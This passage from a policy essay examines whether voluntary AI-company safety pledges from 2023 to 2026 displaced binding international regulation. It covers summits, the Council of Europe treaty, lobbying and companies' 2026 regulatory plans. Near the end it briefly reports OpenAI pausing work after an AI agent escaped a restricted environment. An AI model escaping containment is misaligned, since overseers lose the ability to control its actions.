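Vice President Kamala Harris was blunter about the limits of self-regulation. Speaking in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, she called the pledges "an initial step" and a "minimum" baseline. She argued that, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies (Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). This suggests the pledges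 had not satisfied the administration, but her remedy was legislation by Congress. She offered other countries American domestic policy as a model, along with "new rules and norms" that she did not describe as binding. Her main international announcement was that thirty countries had joined a political commitment on military AI.

### The British summits

By March 2023, before any company had made a pledge at the White House, the British government had decided against early legislation. Its white paper that month asked existing regulators to apply principles that had no statutory force. In a speech a week before the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because it made little sense to write laws for something people did not yet fully understand. He also said that companies should not mark their own homework, and announced a government institute to test their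 models. He proposed an international expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

If Sunak did want a global watchdog in June, he had settled for less by October. The White House pledges came in between, so on timing alone they could have displaced the idea. However, the reason he gave was lack of knowledge, which he could have cited even if no company had promised anything. His remark about homework also suggests that promises alone did not reassure him. At Bletchley, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that recognised the risks of frontier AI but created no legal duties.

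The clearest official link between voluntary pledges and delayed legislation is in a British document on domestic law, the government's February 2024 response to the consultation on its AI white paper. The government wrote that it would consider legislating only if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks and it was not confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively. It also expected every country to need legislation eventually, once understanding of the risks had matured.

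Under that policy, a law comes sooner if companies break their promises than if they keep them. Glachant's model works the same way, with legislation as the penalty for breaking an agreement. So a government publicly adopted something close to displacement as a policy. But the policy concerned a national law, and nothing in it suggests that ministers had dropped plans for an international body.

The main achievement of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was a set of voluntary commitments from companies. Sunak called it a world first that so many leading companies from so many parts of the globe had agreed to the same safety commitments. The leaders of ten countries and the EU also signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI and a statement on cooperation in safety science. None of these texts proposed an agency or a treaty.

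The Seoul meeting fits the worry that governments can announce voluntary pledges instead of making binding rules. But officials had only six months after Bletchley to prepare for it, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, which suggests they were not content to let each company set its own.

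### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is a much better test because it was negotiating a binding AI treaty. In June 2022 its ministers gave a committee the mandate to negotiate the treaty, and the committee finished in March 2024. According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), which draws on interviews about the negotiations, serious bargaining began only in spring 2023, partly because the European Commission had slowed the talks until it had its own mandate. The White House pledges therefore came during the bargaining, and the final treaty requires less of private companies than the early draft did.

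| Date | Text | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Revised first draft | Covered on the same terms as public bodies |
| About 1 June 2023 | American proposal | Excluded, unless a state chooses to include them |
| 7 July 2023 | Chair's draft | General scope with no distinction between public and private |
| 21 July 2023 | *White House pledges announced* | |
| 18 December 2023 | Draft after the second reading | Three options, two of them with looser duties for companies |
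| March 2024 | Final text | Each state must address the risks, but chooses how |

The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) applied to AI systems throughout their life cycle, "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The United States, an observer without a vote, was already trying to influence the process. *The CoE Convention on AI*, by the American research and advocacy group CAIDP, cites a January 2023 report that the US delegation had opposed publishing the first draft.

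The news site Euractiv reported on 6 June 2023, in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, that the United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies, with an option for each state to extend it to companies. Britain, Canada and Israel supported limiting the treaty to public bodies, and the EU opposed it. States usually declare which parts of a treaty they will not apply. The American proposal reversed this practice, which would spare a government the embarrassment of publicly exempting its companies.

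This was more than six weeks before the White House announced the company pledges in July 2023. Euractiv wrote that the US had been pushing to narrow the treaty from "day one", and Hoxtell also found that it had made its position clear from the beginning. The pledges therefore cannot explain the US position, even though American officials could have known they were coming after President Biden's staff met company heads in May.

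The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the chair's text of 7 July, left open whether the convention would cover private companies. The draft neither mentioned them in its article on scope nor excluded them, and an asterisk marked that article as a proposal the committee had not yet discussed.

The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) included the looser options. Option A covered public authorities and private entities alike. Option B applied the treaty directly to public authorities and called for states to take "appropriate steps" about private entities. Option C had a general scope but let states address the risks from private entities "progressively". The American proposal shows that pressure for the looser options came before the pledges, so the differences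 between the July and December drafts don't by themselves show that the pledges weakened the treaty.

The talks stalled in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, but was willing to let states opt out of that coverage.

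Under the compromise in Article 3, a state must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, the state must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Babická and Giacomin, 2024) points out that neither the treaty nor its explanatory report specifies what those measures might be. Of the first ten signatories, only Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies.

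The treaty does not define "other appropriate measures", so a government could argue that a programme of voluntary commitments is one of them. Pledges would then replace binding duties within a binding treaty, a more direct substitution than most critics had in mind. Negotiators are not known to have given this as a reason for the wording. When the United States signed in September 2024, the U.S. Department of State (2024) described the treaty as a shared baseline for "AI activities by governments".

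#### Why the duty on companies became looser

Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic politics and the limits of presidential power. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and the administration could act only under existing law. Its negotiators did not want to get ahead of policymaking at home. They accepted duties for companies that worked on behalf of public agencies, because existing law and policy already covered those. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, connects the American position to the executive order, which he describes as covering only federal agencies. Neither writer cites the pledges as a reason for the American position.

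The argument from limited powers is slightly oversimplified, because the president had some authority over companies. Harris told her London audience that the executive order would require AI developers to submit safety test results to the government. But a duty to report test results is much narrower than a duty to respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and no statute authorized the administration to impose the broader duty.

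The same lack of legislation helps explain why the administration sought pledges. A government that cannot order companies to act can still ask them to, and it will also be wary of promising other countries that it will order them. The pledges and the narrower treaty may therefore have had a common cause, in which case they would appear together even if neither affected the other, as in Lyon and Maxwell's account of voluntary climate programmes that followed a failed tax.

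The small change in the American position is also some evidence against displacement. Under the June 2023 proposal, a state that made no declaration would have had no duty concerning ordinary companies. The final text gives every state such a duty, though a vague one, and requires a declaration, which Hoxtell describes as a success for the European Commission. If the pledges had made the United States less willing to accept duties concerning companies, its position should have hardened after July 2023. It softened slightly instead, presumably because the United States had to concede something to the EU.

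Javadi thinks the EU compromised because of the risk that the United States would withdraw. Hoxtell adds that several EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, cared more about attracting many signatories than about an ambitious text. A strong treaty was less urgent for them because the AI Act would bind companies in their markets whatever the treaty required. This resembles voluntary commitments displacing a binding treaty, except that here the substitute was binding EU law.

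The pledges did not satisfy campaigners or parliamentarians, who months later were still pressing for the treaty to cover private companies fully. During the negotiations, a coalition of civil society organisations demanded that it "equally cover the public and private sectors", in an open letter reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *AI convention must not contain rights carve-outs*. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved an opinion that separate treatment of private companies "creates a significant loophole", and urged member states to apply the convention to them in full (PACE), but neither the campaigners nor the Assembly had the power to overrule the governments.

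The idea of replacing law with voluntary action predates 2023. When the Council of Europe consulted more than 200 participants on possible rules in 2021, a binding treaty had broad support, but some respondents argued that self-regulation could supplement or even replace it. The Council still went ahead with a binding treaty. Hoxtell notes that company representatives attended far fewer plenary meetings after the July 2023 draft appeared. The pledges were made that same month, but he says the representatives held back because they expected the treaty to create no new direct duties for them.

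The drafts even contain faint evidence that the voluntary commitments laid groundwork. The July text did not mention AI-generated content in its article on transparency. The December text included a bracketed proposal for measures to help people detect it. Between the two drafts, the companies that made commitments at the White House promised watermarking or similar tools, and the G7 code recommended them. But the EU was writing a comparable rule into the AI Act at the same time, which is at least as likely a source.

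The convention is a limited test. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whereas most proposals for an agency concerned dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models. The final text also excludes national defence, exempts national security and largely leaves out research on systems not yet available for use, so it might never apply to a company training a dangerous model that it had not released. The pledges on red-teaming and weight security therefore overlapped only partly with what the negotiators were discussing, which gave officials less reason to cite them. An agency for frontier AI would have covered the same subjects as the pledges, and officials might have treated it differently.

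### The United Nations

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. One of its two chairs, James Manyika, was a senior executive at Google. The body's interim report that December discussed what functions international AI governance should perform, from assessing risks to setting binding norms, but the body had not yet decided which institutions should perform them.

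The advisory body's final report, in September 2024, proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency for the time being, but said that states might need to consider a stronger institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

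The advisory body had thus come closest to the climate panel, out of the three models Guterres had offered in July 2023. It made a stronger institution depend on how dangerous AI became. A supporter of displacement could regard this outcome as the moment when demand for an agency faded, but if the pledges had been the main reason for waiting, the obvious condition would have been whether companies kept their promises.

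In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a non-binding, American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In May, Javadi considered a comprehensive binding UN treaty plausible, though he expected the United States, China and many European countries to stay out of it. In September, member states instead agreed on the Global Digital Compact, a weaker text that nearly all of them could accept. It provided for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Hoxtell places both the Compact and the advisory body within a wider trend towards soft law.

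The UN's work continued for more than a year after the White House pledges and led to two new bodies, so the pledges did not end interest in international institutions. They may have affected what kind of institution seemed necessary, but this is hard to tell because anything stronger would have needed American and Chinese consent anyway.

### How much other causes leave for the pledges to explain

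Causes other than the pledges account for most of what governments did. The United States was reluctant to accept binding international duties for its companies both before and after July 2023. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* lists the American political climate among the obstacles to a broader convention, and a State Department official later said that her government did not want regulation that "cracks down on innovation" (Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights*). Rivalry with China was another obstacle. Hoxtell reports that American officials saw the convention partly as a tool in that rivalry, and wanted it to cover national security so that governments that disrespect human rights could not easily join. An agency for frontier AI would have needed China as a member. Governments also disagreed about the danger. Sunak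 thought it too poorly understood for legislation, while Harris insisted that AI safety should cover present harms, such as faulty algorithms that deprive people of healthcare, as well as threats to humanity. Any of these obstacles would have made an agency unlikely in 2023 and 2024, and together they explain most of its absence. The pledges probably had a smaller effect, which was to give governments with no plan for binding international rules something to promote in the meantime. The executive order shows the United States using them this way.

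## What AI companies asked for, lobbied for and spent

Governments had their own reasons for avoiding binding international rules, but AI companies may also have opposed such rules and worked to prevent them. Their public statements cannot settle this, because a company that opposes regulation can still call for it if the rules it describes are distant or unlikely. The changes a company requests when a law might pass, and where it spends its money, are better evidence.

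### Four interests and what they predict

A company's position on AI rules could reflect any of four interests, which lead to different predictions.

| Interest | National rules | An international institution |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the cost of rules | Opposes duties that would apply now, and offers voluntary measures instead | Opposes it, or supports it only for the distant future |
| Avoiding conflicting rules | Wants one national law that overrides state laws | Wants shared standards, but has little need for inspectors |
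| Raising barriers to rivals | Wants expensive tests and licences with few exemptions | Wants certificates that newcomers and foreign firms would struggle to get |
| Getting a brake that also binds competitors | Wants enforceable limits, including on itself | Wants a body that can check every leading developer, including those in China |

Most companies probably have several of these interests at once, and some conduct fits more than one. A weak national law that overrides stricter state laws would both save a company money and spare it from complying with many different laws. If the company still wants a single national law when that law is strict, that would suggest it cares about uniformity and not only about weaker rules. The threshold at which a company wants a rule to apply can also help identify its motive. A company trying to keep out newcomers would want a threshold low enough to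 cover them, whereas a rule meant to slow AI development needs to cover only the few developers near the frontier.

### An agency in public, amendments in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to take the licence away. Six days later OpenAI called for an international agency like the IAEA. The agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. OpenAI also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

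Companies and open-source projects would need no licences or audits for systems below the threshold. OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold but put the systems of the time below it, because it judged their risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. The exemption is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to burden small rivals. But it also meant that OpenAI itself would have needed no licences or audits in 2023, as one would expect if it were trying to avoid the cost of rules.

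OpenAI lobbied European officials on the European Union's AI Act while legislators were writing it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom of information requests to obtain a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to the officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that would have brought strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have applied the label to systems whose text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions.

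To make this case, OpenAI described its own precautions at length, including tools to detect AI-generated images, and called its approach "industry-leading". It appeared to suggest that these measures should be enough to keep its models out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the argument as "trust us to self-regulate". So ten months before the White House pledges, OpenAI was already using voluntary safeguards to argue for lighter law, though this was a European law and not a treaty.

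The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave providers of powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper achieved. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the law's goals. A Commission source told Perrigo that, at an earlier meeting, OpenAI's staff had described their efforts to reduce risk but had not explicitly asked for lighter rules in return.

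The public proposal and the private paper contradict each other less than critics suggested. In both, OpenAI favoured strict rules for future systems and light ones for the systems it was selling. Someone could hold that view out of sincere fear of superintelligence or to postpone regulation for as long as possible. These motives would lead to different positions only when OpenAI's own products approached the threshold for strict rules.

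### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols much like the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul that May. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier safety and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. A company worried about conflicting rules would make that argument, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable law, so waiting for one would also have cost OpenAI less than complying with SB 1047.

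Anthropic took a more mixed position. In July it asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and to rely more on penalties after a disaster than on enforcement beforehand. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and in August its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had adopted voluntary frameworks, but he treated these as groundwork for the law rather than a substitute for it. He argued that the law was useful because other companies had adopted no frameworks and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its framework.

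In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later explained why he had still been ambivalent about SB 1047. Anthropic had found with its own framework that a fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of compliance effort to things that mattered very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. A statute is also harder to revise than a company's voluntary framework. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025, and left binding safety tests for later.

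That is a reasonable argument for letting pledges precede legislation, but it also suits companies that don't want legislation. Until a company names the binding rule it is ready to accept, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is learning from its pledge or using it to stall. Amodei named one in 2026.

Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how industry might capture American regulation, that is, turn it to private benefit at the public's expense. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation or rules that gave some goals too much weight. They named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews and advocacy in 13. Pledges can help set the agenda by giving officials a ready-made list of what AI safety involves. But the interviews are evidence of what experts believed, not of what any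 company did or achieved. They also concern American policy, so they do not show whether companies influenced plans for an international agency.

### Money and state laws

In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI recommended that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Both are voluntary, although the code also helps companies comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The letter is strong evidence that OpenAI saw voluntary agreements as a way to avoid separate state duties, but it is not direct evidence of the company's views on a treaty.

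Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a political action committee that started in August 2025, raised $125 million that year. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. The committee wants one national framework instead of varied state laws, and its first declared target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politics to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic announced the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta about $26 million across all its interests.

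At that point the two campaigns that wanted fewer state rules had more than nine times as much money as Anthropic had given to the other side. Brockman's donation cannot simply be counted as OpenAI's, though, because he gave his own money. As OpenAI's president, he was helping to fund a campaign against the sponsor of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI's policy chief lists among the laws the company has supported (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

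The donors aimed all this election money at American rules. They may also have opposed a treaty, but one was so unlikely that, by the break-even condition in the economic models, it would not have been worth spending much to stop it.

### Three plans for regulation

By June 2026 the most powerful models were close enough to OpenAI's old threshold for the US government to start restricting them. An export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call". OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar order, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

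These events changed what companies faced without a testing law. In 2023 they were free to release a model, but in mid-2026 they were subject to an official's decision, made with no rules and little warning. A company might now prefer a law purely out of self-interest, so its support for one is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been in 2023.

Within about five weeks, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each set out a plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the plans to three regulators: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States; the IAEA; and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

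Amodei's plan has the strictest domestic rules. Models above a compute threshold would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model or reverse its release. Abroad, he wants democracies to form a coalition that would coordinate safety rules, share advanced chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The coalition would slow Chinese developers by cutting off their supplies, without first seeking their agreement to a common limit. That would help a company that wants an advantage over Chinese rivals at least as much as one that wants everyone to slow down.

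In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that developers start by voluntarily sharing frontier models with a US standards body for testing up to 30 days before release. The body would get most of its money from industry, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass them before entering the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis hopes other countries would then agree on shared standards but does not propose a treaty.

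Altman's plan is the most international. In New Delhi in February, he again suggested a body similar to the IAEA (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). At the G7 summit in June, he told leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026)). Writing in the Financial Times in July, he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). Those that stayed out would lose access to frontier models.

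The forum would have some leverage, as would the import bans that Robert Trager's group proposed. But American companies own the frontier models that members would get access to in return. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters at the G7 that common standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models" (Semafor's *AI CEOs talk global standards at G7*). For OpenAI, such an arrangement would help keep foreign markets open as well as make AI safer. It would do little to restrain a country that could build its own frontier models, such as China.

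Amodei and Hassabis also called for a US-led coalition at the summit, but the meeting produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

### Where the companies disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic both call for testing and standards, but they differ greatly on who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's domestic blueprint of June 2026, the outside evaluator cannot block a model's deployment, whereas Anthropic's plan of eight days later gives that power to the government (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026)). These proposals show what the companies asked for once powerful systems were on the market, which the events of 2023 could not show. OpenAI wanted binding procedures but left the final decision on release with the developer.

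OpenAI's position changed in September, when Lehane wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support, and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. He wanted the federal rules to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and not to startups.

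The companies also disagree about open models, whose weights anyone can download. In July Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, persuaded Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to sign a letter supporting them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, a technique for training one model on another's output. Each position suits the business of the company behind it. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who builds or runs models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that competitors can imitate through distillation. Neither position is therefore strong evidence of concern for safety, though this does not make either argument wrong.

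David Sacks, a venture investor and adviser to President Trump, mocked the plan put forward by Anthropic's Dario Amodei as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

### The planned standards body

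On 12 September 2026 Amodei went beyond testing and called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom". Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Three days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea (Digital Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

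Such a body might set safety checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models grew more powerful. It could let competitors coordinate "without forcing individual companies to slow down while rivals continue racing ahead", according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). This is very close to a binding limit on how fast competitors can move, and it would provide the reciprocity that the White House and Seoul pledges lacked.

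The comparison with FINRA is slightly misleading. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry funds FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises it. Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was reviewing a proposal for an AI body with the same structure. Lehane wants a looser arrangement, a voluntary effort that would begin at once, "with or without government support", and complement federal law. Without government backing, the body could not compel companies to join or stay, and its members might have to persuade competition authorities that an agreed slowdown was not a cartel.

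It would then resemble a stronger Frontier Model Forum. Six companies signed the White House Accord, another voluntary text, on 29 September. As in 2023, company leaders had called for binding rules and then agreed on voluntary ones. But in 2026 a large part of the reason was that the federal government resisted most regulation.

### The speeches to the Security Council

Altman and Amodei spoke at the United Nations on 23 September 2026, two days after OpenAI called for the United States to lead an international coalition on AI standards (Ruberry, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the Security Council. Amodei said AI could be a "risk to humanity as a whole" if managed poorly. He asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common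 standards for testing, loss of control and misuse (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels through which governments and companies could share them (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026)). Governments could grant all of these without creating an agency that could enter a laboratory or forbid a training run. Amodei's request for verification comes closest to calling for such an agency, because a treaty on frontier models would need some way to check compliance, but governments could develop a verification method without giving any institution the right to use it.

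The governments' replies tell us more about the obstacles. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when his country leads the G20 in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against exclusive technology blocs and promoted open-source models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any "new global governance structure". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

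Neither American reply relied on company pledges. Trump cited the US lead over China and growth, which supports the view that rivalry between states, rather than voluntary action by companies, was blocking an international institution. The exchange also makes it hard to claim that, by late 2026, the US government was resisting global rules simply because its leading AI companies wanted it to.

Still, Altman and Amodei risked little by giving the speeches, because they could be fairly sure that the United States would refuse, as Trump had already done. Both companies had also released new models in the week before, after calling for a slower pace. A slower pace still allows new products, and those models may have passed every safety test, but a sceptic would reasonably want an example of a release that a company had delayed.

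### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft, organisations that evaluate models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

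This text differs from Amodei's June essay much as OpenAI's paper on the AI Act differed from its public appeals. In June, Amodei wanted models evaluated by a government agency or by private organisations that the government would authorise and inspect, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model based on their findings. Proving to a court that catastrophe is imminent is much harder, and a government could hardly do it for a danger that might develop slowly.

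Anthropic could have wanted court review without wanting weak rules, which would explain part of the gap. The June essay had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the government had recently frozen the company's models overnight. That motive would explain the unlicensed evaluators less well. The draft was an American statute and imposed no duties on any other country.

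### Which proposals would create a binding international body

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Would it create a binding international body? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency, May 2023 | An international authority | Yes, but only eventually |
| Amodei's testing regime and coalition, June 2026 | Each member's own government | No |
| Altman's forum, July 2026 | Nobody, though it could withhold access to American models | No, unless states gave it powers by treaty |
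| Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | The US body, after a voluntary phase | No |
| The three companies' planned body, September 2026 | Its members, by agreement | No |
| OpenAI's US-led coalition, September 2026 | Nobody | No, its purpose is to coordinate standards |
| Requests to the Security Council, September 2026 | Nobody | No, though an agreement on biological weapons could be binding |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A US court, at the government's request | No |

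Only the oldest proposal clearly describes the kind of institution that the pledges may have displaced. Between 2023 and 2026, company leaders asked for stronger domestic rules, while their international proposals moved towards standards, forums and market access. They may have lost interest in an authority that might restrain them, or adjusted to an American government that would not join one.

In OpenAI's latest proposal, a post on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that enough safeguards are in place before passing each limit. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that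 broke the rules. In 2023, OpenAI had wanted an organisation with the power to enforce such an agreement.

### Capture or sincerity

Under the regulatory capture interpretation, companies support regulation when they can shape it and when it burdens others more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. Axios contrasts them with startups and open-source developers. Exempting small models does not remove the problem, because the most dangerous rival to a leading company is the one whose models are about to cross the threshold. In two cases where outsiders saw a company's detailed requests to legislators, the requests were softer than the company's public position.

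*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a version of this argument that holds even if Amodei means what he says. When he called for a slower AI race, Anthropic was leading it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can sincerely believe in rules that also help its position. Many Americans go further and suspect that companies propose AI laws mainly to benefit themselves.

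The companies' requests for regulation may be sincere. A developer can believe that the race is dangerous and still be unable to quit on its own, because its rivals would carry on. It would then keep building while asking governments to restrain everyone, which looks hypocritical but is consistent. OpenAI asked for an international authority before the White House pledges, when nobody was about to create one. Anthropic proposed giving the government power to block Anthropic's own models, and gave $20 million to the side of the regulation debate that much of the industry's money was spent opposing. It also gave outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped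 from a restricted environment.

More than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked Washington in July 2026 to help build a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many of them presumably own shares in their employers and would lose money if a slowdown hurt profits. The appeal is evidence of what these workers want, but it does not show what the companies' lobbyists were doing.

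The design of a slowdown could help distinguish the two readings. If every developer slows to the same rate of improvement, the leader keeps its advantage. If all developers must stop at the same level of capability until they can show that their safeguards work, those behind can catch up, so a leader that accepts this gives up some of its advantage. The checkpoints that Amodei proposes are closer to the second design, which favours the sincere reading. But Anthropic also told the Security Council that it has the industry's best record on preventing these risks, and a company that expects to pass each checkpoint first may not expect to lose much.

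Other tests need only time and access to documents. Lehane has promised to support serious bills even when they are not what OpenAI would have designed, so OpenAI's response to a strict bill that has the votes to pass will be better evidence than another essay. Anthropic's revised draft will show whether the company restores the powers that Amodei described in June. For an international institution, the best test would be whether a company publicly supports an inspectorate that it neither funds nor staffs, and keeps supporting it after the company's own government has rejected it. Company files would help most. The tobacco industry's motives became clear only when American litigation opened its archives. The public has seen little more of AI companies' files than a few papers that officials released or somebody leaked.

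## Audits of what the pledges delivered

The companies' pledges might have done some of the work of an international institution. Researchers have tested this by comparing what companies promised with what they later published. They could test only a few of an institution's functions, because the pledges did not cover the rest.

| Job | What supporters wanted an institution to do | What the pledges attempted |
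|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Write common safety standards and bring national rules into line | Partly: a common outline for safety frameworks, but each company chose its own thresholds |
| License | Decide who may train or release the most capable models | Nothing |
| Inspect | Send auditors into companies and data centres | Nothing, though companies promised to have outsiders test some models |
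| Verify | Check that companies and states keep to the rules | Very little: companies promised to report on their own conduct |
| Share information | Pass warnings about dangers between companies and governments | Yes, in both directions |
| Punish breaches | Restrict deployment or cut off trade in AI | Nothing |
| Cover every state | Bind companies through their governments | Nothing: the pledges covered only companies that chose to sign |

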